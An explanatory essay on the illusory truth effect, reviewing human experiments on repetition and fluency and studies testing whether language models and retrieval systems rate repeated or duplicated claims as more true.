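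People can also mistake a fact they have just read for one they have long known. In the four experiments in *Illusions of knowledge due to mere repetition* (2024), Speckmann and Unkelbach showed 773 people some trivia statements, then asked whether they had known these and other statements before taking part. Kara-Yakoubian (2024) describes the experiments in *Does repeated information trick us into thinking we knew it all along?* In the first, each of the 194 participants read 25 of 50 true statements, such as "A koala's pouch opens rearward", and then judged all 50. They were more likely to say they had already known the statements they had just read. In two of the experiments, participants who claimed to know a statement also had to either name where they had learned it, such as a book or television, or admit that they had not known it. Very few admitted this.

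The second experiment, with 191 people, used only false statements and asked participants whether they had already known the statements were false. Repetition also made them slightly more likely to say they had. This is hard to explain if ease simply feels like truth, because here it made people more confident that a statement was false. Familiarity seems to make people more likely to claim whichever kind of knowledge they are asked about.

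### Learning what ease means

If people treat ease as a sign of truth because experience has taught them to, new experience should be able to teach them the opposite. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this with statements in high or low colour contrast. During training, some participants saw every obvious truth, such as "A day has 24 hours", in easy-to-read colours and every obvious falsehood, such as "Aluminum is heavier than gold", in hard-to-read ones. Others saw the reverse. All then judged unfamiliar claims, and those who had learned that easy-to-read statements were false judged hard-to-read claims true more often than easy-to-read ones.

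In a further experiment, participants who had learned to associate high colour contrast with falsehood went on to treat repeated statements as false. This suggests that people do not keep the causes of ease separate, though they may not treat them as fully interchangeable. Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found the link between ease and truth harder to reverse when the training used repetition instead of colour.

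Unkelbach and Stahl argue in *A multinomial modeling approach to dissociate different components of the truth effect* that repetition automatically makes a statement easier to process, but people's interpretation of that ease is not automatic.

People can also discount ease when they notice an irrelevant cause for it. German students often judged a city they recognised to be larger than one they did not, which is usually a sensible guess. But Oppenheimer found that people stopped relying on recognition when they knew a place for a reason unrelated to its size, as with Chernobyl. Bernstein (2005) describes experiments in which researchers briefly showed people a word just before asking about it. Those who noticed this attributed the word's familiarity to the brief showing, while those who did not notice thought they remembered the word from earlier training. Henderson and colleagues suggest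 that people may likewise recognise repetition as the reason a statement feels easy to process if the repetition is obvious.

Discounting takes memory and attention, as the fame experiments show. Distracted students knew that the list contained only unknown names, but could not use that knowledge when they didn't remember that a name came from the list.

### When ease is a good guide

Relying on ease to judge truth may be reasonable if most of the statements people meet are true. Reber and Unkelbach argue this using the philosopher Alvin Goldman's standard that a belief is justified if the process behind it is reliable. They count a process as reliable if it gets more than half of the answers right.

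They consider only statements that a person has met before, and assume that an encounter makes true and false statements equally easy to process. Let T be the share of these statements that are true and J the share the person calls true because they are easy. The share of correct judgments is then:

accuracy = T × J + (1 − T) × (1 − J)

Reber and Unkelbach set J, the share of statements a person judges true, at 60%, because 71 students in one experiment had called about 59% of repeated statements true. If T, the share of statements that are true, is 90%, then out of 100 statements the person correctly accepts 54 of the 90 true ones and correctly rejects 4 of the 10 false ones, for an accuracy of 58%. The table includes other values of T.

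| Share of statements that are true | Correctly accepted | Correctly rejected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 54 | 4 | 58% |
| 70% | 42 | 12 | 54% |
| 50% | 30 | 20 | 50% |
| 20% | 12 | 32 | 44% |

In most experiments on illusory truth, half of the statements are false, so ease cannot help people tell which are true. Reber and Unkelbach argue that true statements should be more common than false ones outside the laboratory. One reason is that people are generally truthful. Another is that a pyramid has one true height but countless false ones, so the true figure should come up more often than any particular false one. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* reaches a similar conclusion with a formal model, in which giving repeated statements more credence improves accuracy if their source is credible but sometimes wrong.

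The argument supports only a general lean towards believing statements people have met before. True and false statements are equally easy to process in the model, so ease cannot help anyone tell them apart. When 90% of statements are true, a person who accepted every statement would be right 90% of the time, far more often than the 58% in the example.

The result also depends on which statements one counts. A reviewer of the paper considered all possible statements and supposed that one in 1,000 is true, and that a third of the true ones but only one in 1,000 of the false ones are easy to process. Ease would then be strong evidence of truth, raising the probability from 0.1% to about 25%, but an easy statement would still probably be false.

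Reber and Unkelbach say fluency fails as a cue to truth in advertising and political campaigns, where people may repeat falsehoods on purpose. Censorship creates a different problem by keeping true statements unfamiliar. Their argument gives no reason to disbelieve a statement just because it is new.

Some ease reflects quality, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than an incoherent one. But even if ease is a useful cue on average, that doesn't justify relying on it when the ease has an irrelevant cause. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* explains that people are more sensitive to the feeling of ease than to its source.

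### Testing for misattribution in a language model

Researchers need to check that an earlier mention lowers a claim's surprisal without giving the language model a reason to believe the claim. The fame experiments suggest a strict way to rule out such a reason. Suppose the magpie quiz opens with a note that every sentence in it is false. If the model still rates "Magpies can count to nine" as more likely to be true than it would have without the quiz, it cannot be treating the quiz as evidence for the claim. If the rating falls, familiarity may still have had some influence, because the model can use the note to counter it, as undistracted students could use their memory of the list. Researchers could look for that influence by training the model on the sentence, then testing it without the quiz in its context.

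Researchers should vary ease in other ways besides repetition, such as by putting the same claim in more predictable words. If lower surprisal itself raises truth ratings, both changes should raise them. If only repetition does, the model may be treating the earlier mention as testimony.

To test confidence, researchers could follow the arithmetic experiments and make the question familiar but not the answer. The earlier text could mention magpies and counting several times without giving a number. If the model then became more confident but no more accurate, copying the answer from the text could not explain the change. Researchers should also ask the model both whether claims are true and whether they are false, since it might say "yes" more often to any question about a sentence it has seen.

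Finally, researchers could tell the model that the sentence appeared earlier only as a spelling exercise and that someone had chosen it at random. A model that had treated the earlier appearance as testimony should then return to its original estimate. If estimates remain higher for repeated claims but show no rise for new ones, testimony no longer explains the result well, and misattribution becomes much more likely.

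## Language models take the illusory truth test

Repetition makes statements seem slightly but reliably truer to people. Ye and colleagues estimate the effect at g = 0.37 (g is interpreted much like d) after correcting for the larger effects that small studies tend to report. Two studies have tested language models for this effect, both using the same 100 statements. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, compared 1,000 people with text-davinci-003, a now obsolete OpenAI GPT-3 model, and found that repetition raised truth ratings in both. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026), in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, tested four newer models. Repetition raised truth ratings by about a point on a seven-point scale in two of them, barely raised them in a third and did not raise them in the fourth.

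### Fitting exposure and test into one prompt

Griffin and colleagues wanted to know whether a language model could stand in for people in research on persuasion, as mice do in drug research. They wrote about 200 statements and kept 100 that varied widely in how true, interesting, cheerful and important they seemed. The list included "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" and "Death Metal is very popular in Finland".

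Each participant, human or simulated, rated 32 statements and then a second set of 32, half of which had appeared in the first. Each rating used a six-point scale for truth, interest, importance or sentiment (from very sad to very cheerful). A participant might rate how interesting "Most frogs are green" is and later how true it is, or rate its truth both times.

The two phases were harder to run with GPT-3 than with people because GPT-3 kept no memory between prompts, so an exposure phase in one prompt could not have affected a test in another. Training the model further on the statements would have left a trace in its weights, but Griffin and colleagues thought this was more like learning facts at school. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2025) later studied repeated exposure during continued training. Griffin and colleagues could also have added the test after the exposure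 phase in the same prompt. But GPT-3 rated a list reliably only if it copied out each statement before rating it, so every statement would have appeared twice before the test. The prompt would also have become very long, and the model could handle only 4,000 tokens.

The researchers collected the first ratings with one prompt, then summarized them in a new prompt with lines such as "Earlier you rated the interest of 'Most frogs are green' as I2" before asking for more. The model's exposure to a statement was therefore a line about its own earlier answer. Human participants saw one statement per screen and had to rely on their memory of the first phase, though most finished the whole session in about ten minutes.

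### How far the ratings moved

For each statement, let r be the average rating from participants who had not seen it before and r' the average from those who had. Griffin and colleagues fitted this line:

r' = r + offset + tilt × (r − 3.5)

The offset is the rise for a statement that starts at 3.5, the midpoint of the scale. The tilt is how much that rise changes for each point a statement starts above the midpoint.

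When the earlier rating was on a different scale, the offset for truth was 0.54 for the model (95% interval 0.22 to 0.95) and 0.26 for people (0.12 to 0.39). The tilts were −0.18 and −0.15. For a statement that new participants rated 2.5, this gives:

model: 2.5 + 0.54 − 0.18 × (2.5 − 3.5) = 3.22

people: 2.5 + 0.26 − 0.15 × (2.5 − 3.5) = 2.91

| Truth rating when new | Model, after exposure | People, after exposure |
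|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| 3.5 | 4.04 | 3.76 |
| 4.5 | 4.86 | 4.61 |
| 5.5 | 5.68 | 5.46 |

For a middling statement, the model's estimated rise is about twice as large as people's, but the two intervals overlap, so the experiment does not establish that the model was more susceptible. Its ratings also varied much more around the line. Griffin and colleagues warn that the result might not hold for a list of statements written by someone else. Some of the model's initial ratings were strange. It gave "Spiders have exactly six legs" an average truth rating of 6.0, the maximum, while people gave it 2.0.

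Chance is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the negative tilt. It can produce one, because a statement whose first average is high partly by luck will tend to have a lower average the next time. But the same luck would have affected statements that participants rated for truth both times, and their tilt was close to zero (0.02 for the model and 0.05 for people).

### What did not rise

Only truth ratings rose. The model's offsets were −0.20 for interest, 0.03 for sentiment and 0.00 for importance, and people's were all slightly below zero, but none of these differed significantly from zero. So the model was not just giving higher numbers to any statement it had seen.

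The model's tilts were −0.19 for both sentiment and importance, as steep as for truth. The reported intervals exclude zero, although Griffin and colleagues do not mark these tilts as significant. On those two scales, high ratings seem to have fallen after exposure and low ratings to have risen. The ratings included in the summary may be responsible. A model that has just read that it gave a statement 4 for interest may drift towards 4 when it rates the statement's importance. Such a drift would not easily explain why only truth rose on average, but it would mean that the model was responding to more than the statement's reappearance. Listing the statements without their ratings would have avoided this problem.

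Rating truth both times removed the effect. The offset was 0.00 for the model and −0.07 for people. The human result fits Bell and colleagues' finding that people who judge a claim's truth when they first read it show almost no effect of repetition later. The model, however, could have just copied its first truth rating, which was in the prompt. Copying would also explain why repeating an interest, sentiment or importance rating had no effect. The model's null result for truth is also imprecise, with an interval from −0.36 to 0.44.

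This experiment is also a poor test of processing ease. GPT-3 copied each statement from the list of items to rate before rating it, so even a "new" statement had already appeared once in the prompt. One earlier copy is enough to make wording highly predictable. Statements from the first phase and new ones therefore probably differed little in surprisal when GPT-3 rated them. Something else about appearing in the first phase probably raised the truth ratings.

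Griffin and colleagues' data fit two of the explanations they suggest. The network's internal activity may carry some sign that a statement has appeared before, which may make the model more likely to call it true. This would be close to the explanation for the effect in humans. Or the model may have learned from its training text that people tend to treat often-repeated statements as true, and may reproduce the pattern. It would then be imitating the results of human misattribution without needing anything like the ease of processing that people mistake for a sign of truth.

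### Five feeds and four models

Researchers increasingly use language models as simulated social media users to study how misinformation spreads. The results could be misleading if the simulated users do not respond to repetition as people do, so Bouleimen and colleagues repeated the test with Google's Gemma-3-4b, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and OpenAI's GPT-5-nano. The first three are small open models with about 4 to 8 billion parameters.

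The researchers told the model that it was a Twitter/X user and showed it five feeds of four posts each. It could reshare, comment on or ignore each post. One claim appeared in all five feeds, and the other 15 posts appeared once each. In the same conversation, the model then rated the repeated claim and three new ones from 1 to 7 for truth, importance, interest or sentiment.

Bouleimen and colleagues used each of the 100 statements as the repeated claim with ten different sets of surrounding posts, and ran each set three times. For the open models, they did this at two temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among likely tokens). They collected 336,000 ratings and discarded only 155, mostly because GPT-5-nano declined to give a rating or kept behaving like a social media user.

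The design avoids two weaknesses of the earlier one. The prompt contains no list of earlier ratings for the model to copy, and the model answers with a single number as soon as it reads a claim, so claims meant to be new really are new. But the model never rates a claim it has seen only once, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of one mention from the effect of five.

Bouleimen and colleagues estimated the effect of repetition with a mixed-effects model, a regression that accounts for some statements and some sets of feeds getting higher ratings than others. The table gives the estimated difference in ratings between repeated and new claims on each scale.

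| Scale | Gemma-3-4b | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | +0.98 | +1.01 | +0.10 | −0.04 (not significant) |
| Importance | +0.61 | +1.18 | −0.15 | 0.00 (not significant) |
| Interest | +0.08 | +0.53 | −0.11 | −0.26 |
| Sentiment | +0.70 | +0.38 | −0.32 | −0.08 |

On the truth scale, 3 means "possibly false", 4 "uncertain" and 5 "possibly true". Gemma's average rating was 3.82 for new claims and 4.79 for repeated ones, while Qwen's was 3.40 and 4.41. Both averages moved from slightly towards false to slightly towards true, on a list where 65 of the 100 statements were false.

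The evidence that GPT-5-nano shows no illusory truth effect is convincing. In a separate regression of the kind Griffin and colleagues used, its offset for truth was −0.06, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.02, which makes even a small rise unlikely. Its interest ratings fell for repeated claims, which Bouleimen and colleagues suggest could reflect mild scepticism or habituation. Habituation seems likelier, since the truth ratings did not fall and a claim can become dull by its fifth appearance without becoming doubtful.

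The evidence for Llama's small rise is weaker than it looks. Bouleimen and colleagues report that the three runs of each set of feeds produced nearly identical ratings, but their main analysis counts the runs as separate observations. If three matching ratings carry no more information than one, the test statistic for Llama's rise in truth drops from 3.5 to about 2, which is on the edge of conventional significance. The separate regression avoids this problem by using one average per statement, and it still shows a rise of about 0.26 for claims that start at the midpoint. A small effect is therefore likely. The same correction would hardly matter for Gemma and Qwen, whose test statistics are above 35.

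### Illusory truth or higher ratings for everything

Bouleimen and colleagues separate illusory truth from mere exposure by comparing ratings on the four scales. They call the result an illusory truth effect if repetition raises truth ratings more than the others, and mere exposure if it raises all four with no extra gain for truth. Gemma shows illusory truth by this definition, because its truth ratings rose 0.28 to 0.89 points more than its other ratings. They classify Qwen's result as mere exposure, because its importance ratings rose 0.17 points more than its truth ratings. They describe Llama as showing a small illusory truth effect and an inverted exposure effect. At the higher temperature, though, Llama's ratings fell significantly only on the sentiment scale.

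Gemma and Qwen are more alike than their labels suggest. In both models, repetition raised truth ratings by about a point and also raised ratings on the other three scales. Qwen's ratings rose unevenly, with truth gaining about half a point more than interest and 0.63 points more than sentiment.

Gemma's label also depends on where its ratings started. The separate regression takes 4 as the midpoint, and at the higher temperature it gives Gemma offsets of 0.868 for truth and 0.882 for importance. A claim that Gemma would have rated 4 on both scales therefore gained almost exactly as much in importance as in truth. The gap in the main analysis appears because Gemma rated new claims higher for importance (4.49 on average) than for truth (3.82), and claims that start higher gain less. Putting those averages into the regression gives:

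truth: 0.868 − 0.365 × (3.82 − 4) = 0.93

importance: 0.882 − 0.550 × (4.49 − 4) = 0.61

These are close to the 0.98 and 0.61 in the main analysis, so the two analyses agree after accounting for the starting points. But they support different conclusions about how special truth is, as the same regression shows for other starting points.

| Gemma's rating when the claim is new | Rise in truth | Rise in importance |
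|---|---|---|
| 3 | +1.23 | +1.43 |
| 4 | +0.87 | +0.88 |
| 5 | +0.50 | +0.33 |

Gemma's truth ratings rose more than its importance ratings on average across these 100 statements. But if the statements had seemed less important to begin with, the importance ratings might have risen more than the truth ratings.

Importance is also a problematic comparison because a claim that turns up in every feed is one that people are apparently talking about, which is a fair reason to think it matters. A higher importance rating could therefore be a sensible inference rather than an effect of mere exposure. Sentiment is a better comparison, because seeing "The Slateford Aqueduct has 100 arches" five times is no reason to find it more cheerful. Yet Gemma's sentiment ratings rose by 0.70 and Qwen's by 0.38, which suggests that both models tend to give higher numbers to claims they have already seen. Subtracting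 this general rise from the rise in truth ratings leaves 0.28 points for Gemma and 0.63 for Qwen. By this crude measure, Qwen has the larger truth-specific effect, the reverse of the published labels.

Ten of the statements are opinions, such as "Bob Dylan is not a good singer". Repeating them raised Gemma's sentiment ratings by 0.73 but did not significantly change its truth ratings (−0.10). This suggests that Gemma was not simply giving higher numbers to repeated statements, which would have raised both ratings. Qwen's truth ratings for the same opinions rose by 0.50. However, ten statements is a very small sample, and the rating for one of them, "Slavery is evil", may have had little room to rise.

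A preference for the familiar also appears in reward models, the networks that score possible answers while developers train a chat model. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) compared ten reward models' scores for single words with how common those words are in English. When the prompt asked for the "best" thing, all ten gave higher scores to more common words, and seven did so even when it asked for the "worst". After the paper adjusted for positive words being more common, two models did so for "best" and eight for "worst". Being common in English is not the same as being repeated in a conversation, so this is at most a hint about where a tendency like Qwen's could come from.

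### The other posts mattered too

Repetition and the choice of scale and model together explained only 6.4% of the variation in ratings. Differences between statements explained 24.3%, and differences between the sets of feeds, meaning the posts around each statement, explained 25.3%.

In a preliminary analysis of the three open models, ratings of the same statement varied from one set of feeds to another with a standard deviation of about 1.0 rating points, roughly the size of the whole repetition effect in Gemma and Qwen. The average effect is still well measured, because it comes from a hundred statements and ten sets of feeds for each. In any single conversation, though, the influence of the surrounding statements could easily hide the effect of repeating a claim, or be mistaken for it.

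The experiment was not designed to identify which features of the feeds mattered. The share of obviously false posts may be one, since Navarrete and colleagues found that people rate statements as less true when the surrounding statements are plainly false. If models do the same, a fair comparison of repeated and new claims has to surround both with the same posts, as this experiment did.

### Whether the repetition was evidence

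In a social media feed, earlier mentions of a claim may be some reason to believe it. The posts in the sample conversation that Bouleimen and colleagues print have no usernames, so they could come from one person posting five times or five people posting once each. Suppose five people posted independently, and each was only 1.2 times more likely to post the claim if it is true than if it is false. Together, the posts would multiply the odds by 1.2 to the fifth power, or about 2.5, and raise a 50% estimate to 71%. A moderate rise in truth ratings could therefore be reasonable updating on weak testimony. Putting the same account name on all five posts, or telling the model that a fault in the app keeps reloading one post, would remove most of that justification.

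The summary in the earlier experiment looks less like testimony, because a line saying that the model once rated how interesting a statement was gives no information about who believes the statement. This makes the GPT-3 result somewhat harder to explain as updating, even though the experiment is weaker in other ways. But the line includes no warning that many of the statements were false, so the exposure is ambiguous in the way that Mikell and Powell criticized in some human studies.

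Another possible cause is the model's own reshares and comments in the feeds, which stay in the context when the rating phase begins. In the printed conversation, the repeated claim is that a small number of women have tetrachromatic vision and so see more colours. The model ignored the claim in three feeds, reshared it in the last two and then rated it 5, "possibly true". It may have given that rating because it had seen the claim five times, or because it had endorsed the claim twice and was staying consistent.

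Comments can have the opposite effect. In the same conversation, a post called the Orange-tufted Spiderhunter a fish, and the model replied that it is a bird. If that had been the repeated claim, the model could have corrected it several times before rating it. A model that often reshares posts and one that often corrects them would then respond differently to the test even if repetition itself affected them equally. This could explain some of the contrast between Qwen and GPT-5-nano. Researchers could check by replacing all the model's replies with "do nothing" before asking for ratings, or by comparing claims it reshared with claims it ignored.

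The role assigned to the model also matters. The model is told to behave like a social media user and is never told to stop, even though the rating phase is introduced as a new task. It might therefore rate a familiar claim as a typical user would. That is appropriate for a simulation, but it is weak evidence of how the same model would answer someone who sincerely asked whether the claim was true.

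Neither study measured confidence. Their truth ratings combine it with the answer, so on the seven-point scale a change from 3 to 5 reverses the answer, while a change from 5 to 7 only makes it firmer. Neither study compared the ratings with the facts to see whether repetition worsened the models' calibration. The printed ratings are also a poor guide to token confidence. At a temperature of 1, a model picks each token with the probability it assigns to it, so if repeated runs give the same rating, the model must be putting nearly all its probability on that number. A model can therefore be almost certain to print "4", a rating that means it is uncertain about the claim.

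No one measured surprisal either. Every repeated claim had five earlier copies, so surprisal was probably close to the minimum for all of them and varied too little to compare with the rise in ratings. Repeating some claims word for word and others only in paraphrase would make it vary more.

### A benchmark that lists the effect, and the models not yet tested

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of cognitive biases, includes "Familiarity & Fluency (Illusory Truth)" among its 11 categories but provides no figure for illusory truth, because no model rated a repeated claim against a new one. The benchmark groups the categories into four families and measures each family with a single existing data set. For the family that contains illusory truth, that data set asks a model to choose the better of two AI answers, and the score is how often the choice depends on which answer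 comes first. The rates were 30% for GPT-4o-mini, 56% for Llama-3.3-70B and 66% for Qwen2.5-72B.

Another part of the study deals more directly with ease. Huang and colleagues gave Llama and Qwen pairs of prompts that both began with the statement that vivid or recent events are easier to recall. One prompt added that such events often feel more frequent than they are, and the other added that ease of recall is not a reliable guide to frequency. A simple classifier could identify which prompt the models had received from their internal activity, with an average accuracy of about 98% across layers. This result does not by itself show that the models represent reliance on ease as something distinct that could be switched off.

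The follow-up experiments do not support this. When Huang and colleagues altered the internal activity along the direction that separated the two prompts, biased choices became less common, but altering it along random directions had an effect that was not significantly different. The bias score (the share of biased responses) fell by 0.116 with the learned direction and 0.087 with random ones in Llama, and by 0.117 and 0.100 in Qwen. Disturbing the network in almost any way seems to have made it less sensitive to order. The classifier may have detected the difference between two instructions rather than a signal of familiarity that makes claims seem true.

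The direct evidence comes from one large model of the GPT-3 generation, with roughly 200 billion parameters, and four small recent ones. Bouleimen and colleagues also piloted a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, but dropped it because its long step-by-step explanations pushed its answers past the token limit. They left larger models and reasoning models to future work.

They suggest that differences in training, more than size or family alone, determine which models are susceptible. Their four models differ in size, developer and training all at once, so comparing them cannot settle this. Testing several sizes from one family would isolate size, and testing one model before and after its chat training would show whether that training creates the effect or removes it. A reasoning model would also produce written reasoning, which might include the fact that the claim had kept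 appearing in the feed. If the model gave those appearances as support for the claim, that would suggest it was treating them as testimony. If its ratings rose but the appearances were never mentioned, the result would look more like the human effect, although models do not always write down what influenced them.

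## A repeated claim against a more credible source

The posts in the feed experiment should have counted as stronger evidence if more people wrote them. Suppose two answers to a question start out equally likely, and a source that is right 70% of the time gives answer A. By the odds formula, this multiplies the odds of A by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or 2.33, and raises its probability from 50% to 70%. A second source that is equally reliable and makes its errors independently multiplies the odds by 2.33 again. Quoting the first source again leaves the odds unchanged.

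Now suppose a more credible source, right 80% of the time, gives answer B. This divides the odds of A by 4.

| Support for answer A | Probability of A, unopposed | Probability of A, against the 80% source |
|---|---|---|
| One 70% source | 70% | 37% |
| The same source quoted twice | 70% | 37% |
| Two independent 70% sources | 84% | 58% |

Two weaker sources can therefore reasonably outweigh a stronger one, but only if they are independent.

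Many real reports share an origin but add some errors of their own, so they are neither independent nor exact copies. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) consider three agreeing reports from one origin, each right 65% of the time. They calculate that the three count as three independent reports if their errors are unrelated, as about 1.7 if their errors have a correlation of 0.3, and as one if the reports always agree.

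### Invented facts from invented sources

The question matters in practice for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for documents and puts them in a model's context before the model answers. The documents may contradict each other, and some may be copies. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, choose between contradictory documents.

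The study used 7,440 pairs of conflicting descriptions, made by changing one fact at a time about 373 invented people, buildings, products and other entities. One pair of tables describes Sarah Kim, a small business owner, and gives her date of birth as 15 October 1986 in one table and 14 August 1987 in the other. Because she does not exist, the models could not tell from their training which date was right. When the tables had no sources, the models chose the altered facts about as often as the originals.

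The sources were invented too. A table might come from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, a newspaper in an invented town, a person with a common American name or a social media user such as @AthleticRecess3286. The model had to answer with the letter A or B, and the researchers read off the probabilities of the two letters, rescaled to add up to 100%. They defined a model's source preference for a pair as:

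source preference = P(A, with sources) − P(A, without sources)

If a model gives the 1986 date 55% without sources, and 75% when that date comes from the registry and the other from a social media user, its preference for the registry is 20 percentage points. Subtracting the 55% removes any preference the model already had for one date over the other. Many models also prefer whichever table comes first, or whichever comes second, so the researchers presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

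Government sources ranked highest, followed by newspapers, with individual people and social media users at the bottom. Eleven of the 13 models ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models were not just favouring larger numbers.

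### Two sources, or one source twice

Schuster and colleagues then set a claim from a government source against one from social media users, and gave the social media claim extra support in three ways. They measured how much each kind of support shifted the models' source preference and averaged the results across models.

| Support for the social media claim | Users named | Copies of the table | Average shift |
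|---|---|---|---|
| One user, one table (starting point) | 1 | 1 | – |
| Two users named over one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points |
| One user's table shown twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points |
| Two users, each with their own table | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points |

When two users each had a separate table, all the models favoured the social media claim over the government one. When the same two users shared a table, the models favoured the government claim. When one user's table appeared twice, all the models favoured the repeated claim.

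The models responded much more to the number of copies of the table than to the number of users, whereas a model that counted testimony would respond only to the number of users. A second copy made a difference of about 28 points when the number of users was held at two, while a second user made a difference of about 4 points when the number of copies was held at two. These differences are approximate because the averages ignore the direction of each model's shift. The small response to two names over one table could be defended, since both users might be passing on the same report, but showing the same user's table again gives no reason to believe it more.

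Most models also favoured a table that was repeated without a source over one that appeared once with a source. Repetition had a larger effect when neither claim had a source, so the source labels kept some influence. Begg and colleagues' experiments with unreliable sources are the parallel in humans.

The experiment separates repetition from evidence well, but it does not isolate ease of processing. A second copy of a table repeats the wording and also adds another record to the context, and either could cause the shift. In *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) varied the number of records without repeating any text. They gave four small open models 160 words from one source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text raised the probability of the answer it supported, relative to the opposite answer, by 10 to 33 percentage points.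 Merging the records of four different sources into one lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points. Some of the effect of a repeated table may therefore come from the number of tables rather than from how predictable the wording is.

Another possibility is that the models copied the repeated date. Both dates were in the answer options, but the repeated one appeared twice in the text and its rival only once, so induction heads would have had more to match. The researchers did not measure surprisal or ask the models how likely each date was to be true, so their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

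### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first tried instructing the models to assess the credibility of the sources behind each option, adding, "Simple repetition of information should not influence your choice." This moved answers back towards the more credible source. It also reduced the effect of one user's repeated table more than that of two users with a table each, as it should. In most cases, though, it did not restore the original ranking of sources.

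They then fine-tuned Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same answer with and without a repeated table. The training used two copies of the model. The "teacher" stayed fixed, while the "student" received a small set of extra trainable weights. Each training example came in a plain version with two tables and a version that repeated one of them. Training minimised this loss:

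loss = 0.2 × D(teacher on plain version ‖ student on plain version) + 0.8 × D(teacher on plain version ‖ student on repeated version)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. For two possible answers, it is the sum over both answers of p × log(p ÷ q), where p is the teacher's probability for an answer and q is the student's. It equals zero when the teacher and student assign the same probabilities.

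Suppose the teacher gives the government's answer a probability of 70% on the plain version. The student starts identical to the teacher, so the first term is zero. If repeating the social media table lowers the student's figure to 40%, the second divergence is 0.7 × log(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.3 × log(0.3 ÷ 0.6), or 0.18, and the loss is 0.8 × 0.18, or about 0.15. The student can reduce the loss by moving back towards 70% when a table is repeated. The first term penalises it if its answers to the plain version change as well, as they could if it learned to ignore sources altogether. The researchers finished with 200 training steps on the first term alone to protect the original preferences further.

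They trained the student on 1,500 conflicts involving newspapers and individual people, then tested it on other entities, with government and social media sources that were not in the training data. The tests also included a prompt telling the model to consider credibility.

| | Original model | Trained model with credibility prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Government against no source: preference without repetition | 29.6 | 21.5 |
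| Government against no source: shift from repetition | 45.9 | 9.55 |
| Government against social media: preference without repetition | 3.4 | 9.1 |
| Government against social media: shift from repetition | 33.2 | 7.2 |

In the comparison with no source, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government. In the comparison with social media, the effect fell by 78.3%, but the preference for government nearly tripled, so the method did more than remove a response to repetition. These figures measure the combined effect of the training and the prompt, not the effect of the training alone. The original model preferred government over social media by only 3.4 points, so even a much smaller effect of repetition could have reversed that preference.

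Telling a model to discount repeated reports can make it less accurate if the reports contain independent information. Shao and colleagues told models to use only the earliest report from each source and count it once. When three reports under one source label had erred independently, this instruction raised the typical error of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 from almost zero to about 21 percentage points. When the reports always agreed, the instruction reduced the typical error of the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, which tended to overcount, from about 18 points to 3.

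### Real questions and news reports

Schuster and colleagues made models choose between two answers, without reasoning first, to questions about things the models could know nothing about. Letting them reply "Can't be answered" changed little, because most models still usually chose an answer even though nothing in the prompt settled the question. Experiments closer to real retrieval have found strong effects of repetition in some settings and none in others.

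Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models up to ten documents opposing their initial answers to contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable. The documents were either different real web pages or paraphrases of a single page.

| Model | Changed answer with different pages | Changed answer with paraphrases of one page |
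|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Different pages changed answers faster, but paraphrases changed more answers in the end. Naphade calls this an illusory truth effect. However, a language model wrote the paraphrases, while the different pages came straight from the web. Schuster and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models favour text written by language models, so clearer or more familiar prose could explain some of the difference. Paraphrases also lost much of their advantage when the context already contained a document on each side.

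Repeating a document has little effect when no other source conflicts with it. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026), giving models up to five copies of the same document barely changed how often they answered correctly. The only significant changes were a gain of 3 to 4 percentage points in a 1-billion-parameter model with two or three copies, and a drop of about 3 points in a 3-billion-parameter model with five.

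A model may also have to decide whether to accept a claim that nobody disputes. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, gave four models news reports containing 80 false claims about invented people and asked whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models answered yes.

| Reports in the prompt | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
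|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies from one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three copies from three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies from three outlets, with a note that they share one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |

Schuster and colleagues also tested Llama 3.2 3B, and in their study it favoured a claim when the same user's table appeared twice. Here, three copies from one outlet had no such effect, and the model accepted the claims only when the copies were attributed to different outlets. It still accepted them when told in a note that the outlets were not independent. In phi4, extra copies and extra outlets both raised acceptance.

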